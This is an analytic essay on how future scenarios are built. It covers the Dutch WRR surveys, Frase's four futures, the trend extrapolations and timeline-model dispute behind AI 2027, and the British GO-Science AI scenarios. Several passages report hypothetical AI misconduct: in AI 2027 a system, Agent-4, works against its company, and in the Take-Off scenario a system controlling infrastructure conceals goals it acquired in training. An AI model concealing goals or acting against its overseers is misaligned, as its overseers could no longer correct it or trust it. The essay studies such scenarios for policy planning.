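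The last claim is partly a matter of definition. The welder may still want the job he had. The two views disagree about whether he has lost an income, which the guaranteed minimum partly replaces, or a place in society, which it doesn't. The disagreement would be the same if the example were an insurer that hands its claims to an AI system instead of a shipyard.

Some of the claims are factual, however. The liberal scenario assumes that many people with a guaranteed minimum would choose to work shorter hours, which would spread the available work over more jobs. If they kept their hours, the scenario would work less well, even for someone who shares its values. The socialist scenario also depends on whether employers who must shorten the working week hire more people or produce less.

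The Council also applied the same limits to every view. It divided production into twenty industries and used linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best result within fixed constraints, to see how far the economy could meet each view's demands. It also traced the flow of money through the welfare state because, as the Council put it, every guilder put to good use must also come from somewhere. These checks made it harder to promise everything under any view, but the Council would not say whether the policies were ultimately feasible.

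A third future, which followed from the sociocratic Christian Democratic view, was one of "voluntary austerity," in which people deliberately consume less for the sake of the environment and of poorer countries. Van Zweeden reports that, according to the accounting, indirect taxes would have to double and average income per adult, before taxes and benefits, would fall by a fifth, from 25,000 to 20,000 guilders a year. The government would return some of the money as basic incomes, partly to people who left paid work to care for others.

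The Council worked out full socio-economic futures for only three of the six views. It explained, for example, that a technocratic-liberal future would have been too similar to Interfutures. The Council wrote in its summary that none of the developments would come about as described, because other political forces would keep each view from dominating.

### What became of the surveys

In a retrospective review, the WRR concluded that a survey of the future should be judged by whether it is useful in making decisions, not by whether it comes true. Forecasts had generally proved inaccurate, and a useful forecast could prevent what it described if the government acted on it in time. The WRR recommended stating uncertainties and value choices openly so that politicians and citizens could make those choices themselves.

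By this standard, neither survey had done very well. Officials needed figures for their plans, so they used the 1977 survey mainly as a forecast, which the Council had never intended. They could not misread the 1983 survey this way, but they had little use for it. By then the government regarded spending cuts and a return to the market as inescapable. Resistance to scenario A had almost disappeared, and people with a shared plan had a reason to avoid information that might disturb it. The survey's breadth may also have reduced interest in it, since each ministry cared most about its own field.

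Another difficulty acknowledged in the review is that people do not act on a scenario they consider patently unrealistic, so even a scenario that makes no prediction must be somewhat credible as a description of what could happen. This difficulty applies to the 1983 report, whose readers were meant to take six societies seriously even though, according to the report, none of them would ever exist.

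### Peter Frase's four societies

The American writer Peter Frase used a simpler scheme in "Four Futures", a 2011 article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, and in a 2016 book of the same name. He assumed that machines would eventually do nearly all necessary work, then asked whether resources would be abundant or scarce, and whether people would live as equals or a small elite would control what the machines produced. The combinations of answers give four societies, which he called ideal types and illustrated from science fiction.

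Frase calls a future with abundance and equality communism. People have what they need without working for wages, and any remaining competition is over things like reputation. Abundance under an elite leads to rentism. Machines could copy almost any object at almost no cost, but a few people own the designs and charge everyone else to use them. Most people struggle to pay because nobody needs their labour, and much of the remaining work consists of inventing, advertising and guarding property.

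Equality under scarcity produces socialism. Machines have replaced human labour, but energy and materials are still scarce, so society has to plan and ration consumption. Prices can still do part of this if everyone has a similar income. The fourth society, with scarcity and an elite, is exterminism. The rich no longer need the poor as workers and regard them as a danger. They retreat behind walls, rely on soldiers and prisons, and in the extreme case kill the poor.

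Each of the WRR's futures contains people who want it, or at least want the principles behind it, but hardly anybody wants Frase's exterminism. It results from the elite's position and its willingness to put its own safety first. One of Frase's axes therefore describes who has power, and the other depends largely on technology and the natural environment. Only the choice between equality and hierarchy resembles a value orientation, and a society can end up with hierarchy even if most of its members prefer equality.

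Frase said that he was assuming away the problem of how to organise work that people still have to do, in order to see other problems more clearly. This makes rentism easy to understand, because a shortage of goods cannot explain the poverty in it. But it also leaves out the decades in which machines do only some jobs and workers can still strike. Whether a country ends up with equality or hierarchy may well depend on what workers achieve while employers need them. Frase did not claim that any society would match one of his types, and he thought that elements of all four already existed.

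### Pure positions in the AI debate

Some writers on AI hold positions almost as pure as the WRR's. Three of them show how the choice of a problem leads to a solution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a machine much more intelligent than humans, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that technology and markets make people better off, and that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that it could have prevented, so he wants development to go faster. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, issued a statement in 2023 with her co-authors on an earlier paper. They pointed to harms that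 companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking data, and called for transparency and accountability.

Disagreement over a worldwide halt follows the pattern that the WRR found in the energy debate. Yudkowsky and Soares see a halt as the solution, while Andreessen sees it as the problem. Gebru and her co-authors, responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, thought its talk of distant catastrophe distracted people from what companies were already doing. One could write a future from each position. Governments would ban the most powerful systems in the first, remove obstacles to building them in the second, and make companies answer for the harm they do in the third.

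These three positions include beliefs about facts as well as values. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both want people to live, but they disagree about what a superintelligent machine would do, and evidence and argument bear on that. If Andreessen came to believe that such a machine would kill everyone, he could want to stop it without changing his values. Scenarios that turn their disagreement into a "safety society" and a "progress society" would make a dispute about facts look like a difference in values.

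The WRR's second distinction had the same weakness. Trust in nuclear engineers depends partly on a person's values, but also on how often they believe reactors fail. The method works best where people could agree about the facts and still want different things, as with the welder's income and his place in society. Where they disagree about the facts, the author should say so and, if possible, build a scenario for each set of values under both factual assumptions. For example, a scenario that puts safety first in a world where powerful AI turns out to be easy to control would show what people gave up by being cautious.

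### Caricature and its uses

The most common complaint about these exercises is probably that nobody thinks like this. The WRR partly agreed. In 1980 it wrote that its technocratic and sociocratic positions would produce "rather caricatured" futures without the political philosophies. In 1983 it warned that the approach might irritate readers, since nobody sees all of society as a technocratic liberal would.

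Van Zweeden thought the six views mapped Dutch politics fairly well, but he had a more specific objection. He easily recognised the Christian view in favour of austerity, because the well-known writer Bob Goudzwaard was arguing for it, but he struggled to imagine which party or group held the sociocratic-liberal and sociocratic-socialist views. This matters more than the exaggeration, because real supporters of a view can complain when an author describes it unfairly, as the Council invited people to do at its symposium. A view without supporters may have been included only to fill an empty cell in a table.

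An ideal type exaggerates what follows from a principle, while a caricature exaggerates whatever makes its subject look foolish. The two are easy to confuse, particularly for an author who dislikes the principle. One reasonable check is to ask a supporter whether she accepts each step from principle to scenario, even if she dislikes the result. A socialist might accept that shorter hours and more public spending leave less for private consumption. She would object if the scenario also included grey buildings and empty shops, because her principles don't require them.

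The main argument for pure cases is that moderate ones make the choice between values hard to see. The Council wanted to counteract a long-standing Dutch tendency to treat social questions as non-political. A compromise on unemployment, with slightly shorter working hours and a slightly simpler benefit, would probably have offended few people in 1983, but readers would not have seen that they had to choose between a right to work and a right to an income.

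Van Zweeden's review shows that the pure cases could also help people understand the mixed ones. He compared them with the policies of the coalition then in power and found mainly technocratic-liberal elements in those policies, and a few from the sociocratic Christian view. The sociocratic liberals' guaranteed basic income matched the government's policies least. He also noticed that all three worked-out futures contained reasons for a thorough reform of social security. He therefore thought a compromise was less unlikely than the politicians' public positions suggested.

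The pure cases could not show resistance, because each scenario assumes that one view prevails. As the WRR acknowledged, opponents therefore play only a minor part and major social conflicts are absent. In the austere society, no trade union strikes when average income falls by a fifth, and no party wins an election by promising to restore it. A Dutch minister could learn from the report roughly what austerity would cost, but not whether she would stay in office if she introduced it.

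## How is a scenario built by extending trends?

The Dutch council stopped extending trends in 1980, partly because doing so had hidden so many choices about values. Writers on AI have returned to the practice because several quantities that matter to AI have grown at fairly steady rates for years. Extending these trends lets a writer put dates on events, which the council's pure societies did not allow.

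The method can work without a story. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), if growth continues at its observed rates, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. This shows what would have to be built, but not who would build it or whether nearby residents would accept the power lines.

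*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) adds people and governments to projections of this kind. It starts in mid-2025 and follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published it. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the new one as its promised sequel. The main page of *AI 2027* credits the earlier scenario with predicting training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports, more than a year before ChatGPT.

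The authors give predictive accuracy as their goal, so *AI 2027* is a forecast as well as a scenario.

### The trends the authors chose

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Chips had been getting about 1.35 times as efficient each year. Production was also growing, but it was limited by the capacity to package chips and make their memory. Dean assumed that capacity for both would double each year, then lowered the growth rate to 1.65 times a year because newer chips are harder to make. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives growth in total computing power of roughly 2.25 times a year. He also expected the leading company's share of all chips to grow by half each year, so its own computing power would grow about 3.4 times a year,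 or fortyfold in three years.

The authors used a measure of AI ability from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and works out how long a task can be before an AI system succeeds only half the time. It calls this length the system's 50% time horizon. The length is the time a person would need, so a system with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

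In early 2025, METR's data showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since 2024. The faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, chose 4.5 months as a compromise between the two. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start". The main scenario relies heavily on such lines only until the end of 2026.

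Once AI systems start to speed up AI research, there is no long record to extend, so AI 2027 uses an estimated "progress multiplier" for each stage of its story. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, which means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the supply of chips does not speed up with them, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

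The authors dated each later milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it and then shortening that time to allow for AI's help. For example, if people would need five years for a step in software, a constant multiplier of 10 would reduce that to six months. Both the estimate of human time and the multiplier are judgements. Dean regards his projections of chip supply and of who gets the chips as largely independent of the scenario, but says that his projections of how OpenBrain uses its chips depend heavily on it.

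### From trend lines to a story

The authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on to an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. Working in chronological order meant each event had to start from the conditions the previous one left.

In mid-2026, for example, Chinese leaders consider whether to steal OpenBrain's current model or wait for a better one, since they may get only one chance. They wait, and steal the next model in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a well-defended site. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, seems to be working against the company. By then China is only two months behind, so stopping appears to risk losing the lead.

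The story splits when a committee of company managers and officials must decide what to do. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they chose the outcome and then looked for the most likely way to reach it from the same starting point. This makes it close to what Börjeson and colleagues call a normative scenario, although the authors stress that they do not recommend the choices in it.

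The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn them into a narrative. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepted that so much detail made the story less likely to be true but valued the definite hypotheses it provided.

When the authors began writing, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought the chance was 50%. By the time they published, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, yet still think the event will more likely than not come after 2029.

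About 25 tabletop exercises also informed the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, each one has 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the development of AI from April 2027, when an American company has an AI system that outperforms its best programmers and China has stolen a copy. The exercises start there because the authors regard it as the last point in their story that is anywhere near a robust prediction. Cyberattacks happen every time, and most rounds end with superintelligence. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few rounds have escalated to a world war.

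These exercises are good for finding moves that an author working alone would miss. They are poor evidence of how likely each move is, since the players have only an afternoon and don't answer to voters. The variety of outcomes is still informative, because groups that began with the same technology and the same theft reached very different outcomes.

More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and technical work. The acknowledgements include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods, so being listed does not imply agreement. One contributor, David Abecassis, wrote an alternative branch. The project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

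### What one doubling time can change

An example using METR's later measurements shows how much a forecast depends on the doubling time. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Suppose an author wants to know when AI systems will manage tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The horizon must grow by a factor of 167/12, or about 13.9, which takes about 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9).

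| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Time for 3.8 doublings | Rough date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Anthropic's reading of June 2026 | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 24 to 25 months | February 2028 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the first and last rates, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the middle one. All three rates have some basis in data, but the dates they produce are more than a year apart. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings, and the dates produced by the fastest and slowest rates would then be more than two years apart.

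An error in the starting point matters less. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the 12-hour figure were too high by that much, the trend would reach a working month only about one month later at the fastest growth rate and two months later at the slowest.

The projected date for a given ability depends heavily on the reliability required. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability but only 15 minutes at 80%. If that fourfold gap persists, AI will reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks two doublings after it reaches 50%, a delay of six months at the fastest rate and thirteen at the slowest.

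In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a system usually completes and others that it usually fails. If a system completes nearly every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 60. The estimate then depends on a few very long tasks, and people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. The working month in the table is ten times longer than that, so nobody can yet check directly whether the trend is on course to reach it.

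### The dispute over the timeline model

*AI 2027* needed a date for its first major milestone, the "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic define this as the point when an AI company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

In their simpler model, they started from the 15-minute horizon at 80% reliability and asked how many doublings it would take to reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. They disagreed widely about what that horizon was. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Lifland set it at ten years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not the best experts.

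They also had to decide whether the doublings would keep the same pace. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they would, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. He thought the doublings might speed up because a person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, while the step from one day to two may be harder.

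In the best-known published criticism, a computational physicist who examined the code in 2025 objected to this faster curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. That total stays below 45 months however large *n* becomes, so the curve implies an infinite time horizon before the end of 2028, whatever the starting point. The critic reported that the model's most common arrival date was still in 2026 when the starting horizon was changed from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds.

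The authors' own disagreement clearly shows the effect. The times below leave out their adjustments for cost, speed and AI's help with research.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | At a constant pace | With each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This delays the superhuman coder by more than two years at a constant pace, but by only eight months on the faster curve. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the curve, for which the critic found little evidence. METR's horizons had grown faster since 2024, but they might have moved to a quicker constant pace or had a single boost from new training methods. The critic also objected that the authors had treated the 10% figure as certain, and that a graph they had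 promoted did not accurately show their model's output.

Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several of the mistakes, including the graph, but not the conclusion. The project paid the critic $500. Lifland argued that nobody has data on how AI systems progress from month-long tasks to year-long ones, so any forecast has to include judgement, and that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 remained a serious possibility. A May 2025 revision of the model moved his median from 2027 to 2029. In December the authors reported a separate programming error in their more complex model. The error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and had moved that model's median by about nine months.

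Lifland is right that a constant doubling time is also an assumption. But if the forecasters use judgement to choose both the curve and the target, their model mostly shows what follows from their own views, and its agreement with those views is weak evidence for them. The forecasters have since added a notice that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

The complex model starts from the point at which AI systems reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. One gap is working without outside feedback, such as ready-made tests that show whether a program runs. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for this and Lifland 6, while forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 18. Schwarz reports in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that FutureSearch's overall median date for a superhuman coder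 was 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* doubted the whole approach because people tend to discover new gaps once AI systems have crossed the old ones. Someone replied in the same discussion that earlier tests had been more obviously far from the goal.

### How 2025 compared with the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that the quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

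For each quantity, the graders estimated the actual pace of change relative to the predicted pace, so 1 means the same pace and 0.5 means half. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. By a simple calculation, that is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 difficult problems it checked, so flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

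The graders then averaged the results within each category and combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders decided against this because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace, and they cared more about what AI systems could do. Their choice is reasonable, but it changed the result about as much as many of the predictions did. The authors later revised their overall figure to "more like 75%", which is a separate estimate from the 75% mean.

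They used the result to move the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the shift from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025, and finishes at the end of 2027, after 32 months. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so the shift would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect investment in chips and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved the shift to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Without this adjustment, dividing by 0.75 would give August 2027 to late 2028.

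Stretching the scenario's timeline in this way assumes that everything slows down together and that the early years are a guide to the later ones. The graded year was also the easiest to predict, since its predictions came mostly from extending trends in straight lines. Some of the qualitative predictions described things that were already true when the scenario was published, as the graders admit in one case.

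Some evidence has arrived since the grading. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. For 2026, the scenario gives the leading company $55 billion in annual revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources for the figure in its title. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that puts the company's value well below the scenario's.

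### Slower forecasts

Many forecasters expect much longer timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

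However, the panel was forecasting something more demanding than a superhuman coder. Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that could write all of OpenBrain's software but practised family law poorly would not qualify. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

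Definitions can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. A year earlier, the first median had been 13 years later and the second 48 years later. Revisions that large suggest that the slower forecasts are no more settled than the fast ones.

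Some people who work closely on AI also doubt the fastest timelines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%, using its own definition of the term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as possible in the coming years. A ministry could treat those two extremes as separate scenarios, much as the labour ministry did with fast and slow progress in its matrix.

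The technology publisher O'Reilly also uses trends without extending them to a date. It sets out two scenarios for AI, an "economic singularity" within the decade and a "normal technology" that takes decades to spread, and asks which one each new development supports. Rising use of data centres over several years would support the first, while company projects that never get beyond a trial would support the second. This avoids false precision but gives little help to a planner who needs to know whether to hire trainers in 2027 or 2035.

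### The trend, its effects and the response

A scenario like *AI 2027* combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a trend will continue, that it will cause the next event, and that institutions will then respond as the author describes.

Evidence for the first is easiest to find where the trend concerns physical things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. Since chips also keep improving, Epoch AI expects the two companies' computing power to grow about fourfold for another year, a little faster than Dean's 3.4. But Dean expected the production of silicon wafers to slow growth after 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a later scenario and borrows from Dean's work, assumes that the world's total computing power will be growing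 by a factor of only 1.25 a year by 2031, mainly because there will be too few of the machines that print circuits onto chips.

It is harder to establish whether a continuing trend causes the next event. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect the same benchmark scores can still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. In *AI 2027*, longer time horizons lead to automated coding, which speeds up research. But METR measures time horizons on tasks that come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, while a researcher often has to decide what is worth trying.

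The 2025 grading gives some reason to doubt this link, because AI systems could do longer tasks roughly on schedule, but the expected boost to research had not followed. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027. (It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published by mistake.) Yet they estimated that AI was speeding up research at the end of 2025 by about as much as they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

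The data on that boost are poor. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project did not know of this trial when it wrote the scenario, and explained in reply to a reader that its starting estimate had therefore been too high. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but people can misjudge their own speed, and faster coding does little to speed up an experiment that is waiting for chips.

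The institutional responses in the scenario do not come from extending trend lines. The president decides against nationalising OpenBrain, China gathers its researchers into one project, and the White House settles for a joint committee. Public reactions can redirect a trend, but in this scenario the public's intense dislike of OpenBrain does not stop the work.

One of these responses rests on a doubtful assumption. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but its later grading of the 2025 predictions found the leading companies only zero to two months apart. If that were still true in October 2027, a committee that stopped Agent-4 would hold back one company while others continued with systems almost as capable. The government would then have to stop every company or accept that development would continue. A reader could not predict that choice from more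 accurate figures for chips and time horizons. The scenario's two endings share the same figures up to that month and diverge only at the committee's decision.

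## How are many uncertain drivers reduced to a few scenarios?

*AI 2027* follows one path in detail and branches only near the end. A government that plans schools, policing and pensions also has to consider scenarios in which AI progress slows or anyone can download a powerful model. The two-axis method would give that government four scenarios, but most drivers would not be used to distinguish them.

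Planners who use morphological analysis list the drivers and the possible states of each, form every combination, and remove those with incompatible states. They often judge pairs of states instead of whole combinations. Suppose a group has five drivers with two states each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If the group decides that weak AI is incompatible with very heavy use of it, the other three drivers can still vary, so this decision removes 2³ = 8 combinations. If it also decides that open access to powerful models is incompatible with strong safety, that rules out 8 combinations too, but the first decision already removed 2 of them, so 18 are left.

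If each driver has two possible outcomes, five drivers give 40 pairs of outcomes to judge but only 32 full combinations, so judging pairs saves no work. With nine drivers there are 144 pairs and 512 combinations, so the saving is large. Either way, more combinations usually survive than can be written up, and someone has to choose among them.

### The British scenarios of 2023

In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which gives British ministers scientific advice, used a version of this method to write five scenarios for AI in 2030. The office worked quickly because the results were needed for the AI Safety Summit that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the steps.

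More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and reviews. The team listed 27 uncertainties, from the supply of computing power to public sentiment, grouped them into five critical uncertainties, and described two extreme outcomes for each. At the low end of capability, for example, AI systems answer requests under human supervision, while at the high end they set their own goals and improve themselves.

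That gave 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting. The writers brought back intermediate values only after this, as scores from 1 to 5.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
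|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last column never rises above 3. GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable worlds because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, and it wanted to test such action under difficult conditions. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in a policy. But GO-Science also concluded that governments would be unlikely to regret stronger international collaboration. Its five scenarios show a lack of cooperation causing trouble, but none includes strong collaboration, so readers cannot see what problems would remain if countries cooperated.

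Grouping the 27 uncertainties also hid some combinations before anyone could consider ruling them out. At the high end of "use", people rely on AI every day, companies disclose that they use it, government and businesses consult the public, and the public feels positive about AI. A country where everyone uses AI at work but most people hate it has no clear place on that scale.

### Six drivers with five levels

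The set soon became outdated, and GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which officials wrote with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replaced it in June 2026. GO-Science kept the five uncertainties with some changes and added a sixth, labour displacement. Labour displacement had been part of "use", but how many people use AI is a different question from how many lose their jobs to it.

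Each of the six uncertainties now has a five-level scale, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible profiles. Reviewing each for one minute would take about 260 hours. GO-Science reports no new count of excluded profiles and no new vote. It reviewed the evidence and rewrote the scenarios, and four of the five have a clear predecessor in the earlier set. The choice that experts made in 2023 therefore still shapes the later set, even though they made it before many of the developments that prompted the revision.

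| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028. AI systems write nearly all code but still do poorly at open-ended work, and most organisations give them little freedom to act. Few people lose their jobs. *Open Frontier* has the same slowdown, but models that anyone can download become nearly as good as the best private ones, which benefits both businesses and criminals.

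In *Augmented Growth*, AI can do most of what a remote worker can, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. Major accidents have pushed developers and allied countries to take safety seriously. People still review the AI's work and deal with clients, unemployment stays steady, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. However, many workers can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails.

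In *Transformation Economy*, AI is equally capable, but two American companies supply most of it and employers use it to replace staff. Only half of those replaced find new work. Falling wages and rising unemployment reduce spending enough to cancel almost all the growth that AI should have brought Britain, and much of the profit goes abroad.

In *Take-Off*, AI systems automate AI research and, from 2029, outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task. The economy grows about as fast as it did after the Second World War, while unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading system controls critical infrastructure and conceals goals it picked up during training. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race with China.

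GO-Science calls the middle level of capability a continuation of current trends, but dates it later than METR's trend line would. By the calculation in the previous section, that line reaches tasks of one working month between early 2027 and early 2028, while GO-Science includes this ability in its picture of 2029 or 2030. The later date is reasonable, because a company that replaces its claims department with AI needs much better than even odds of success, on work much messier than METR's tasks.

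### One capability level, two worlds

*Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* differ widely, even though the best AI is equally capable in both. In *Slow Burn*, for example, an accountancy firm with sixty staff rents a model from a cloud provider to prepare tax returns, which an employee checks. Its partners worry about who would be liable for a mistake, and some clients object to any use of AI. The firm hires fewer trainees but dismisses almost nobody.

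In *Open Frontier*, the firm downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and cheaply adapts it to its own files. It then gives the model access to client accounts and lays off junior staff and a few managers. Criminals can also adapt the model and strip out its safeguards. AI systems in this scenario can run hacking campaigns for weeks, and attackers mostly stay ahead of defenders. In *Slow Burn*, defenders generally keep up, partly because AI finds and fixes software faults before anyone exploits them.

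The two scenarios also differ on all five of the other scales, so comparing them can't show whether open models cause the layoffs and the attacks. The slowdown has different causes too. In *Slow Burn*, developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and reach the limits of present designs. In *Open Frontier*, international conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and conflict would encourage cyberattacks whether or not models were open. GO-Science also notes that open models have some security advantages, since more people can examine them.

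A ministry that wanted to isolate the effect of openness could take *Slow Burn*, change only the gap between open and private models, and work out what would follow. The result might be less dramatic than *Open Frontier*, but the ministry could use it to decide whether to restrict open models.

### What changed after 2023, and why

An annex to the 2026 scenarios matches each one with its closest predecessor.

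- *AI Disappoints* became *Slow Burn*, because AI now seems unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even if progress slows, companies can still find new uses for the systems they have.
- *AI "Wild West"* became *Open Frontier*, with more attention to the opportunities that open models create. Its capability score fell from 3 to 1.
- *AI Disrupts the Workforce* became *Transformation Economy*. Its score for adoption rose from 3 to 5 because AI could not displace so many workers unless a great many firms used it.
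- *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* became *Take-Off*, absorbing *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which also concerned powerful systems that behave in unintended ways. Its score for safety fell from 4 to 1.
- *Augmented Growth* is new. GO-Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

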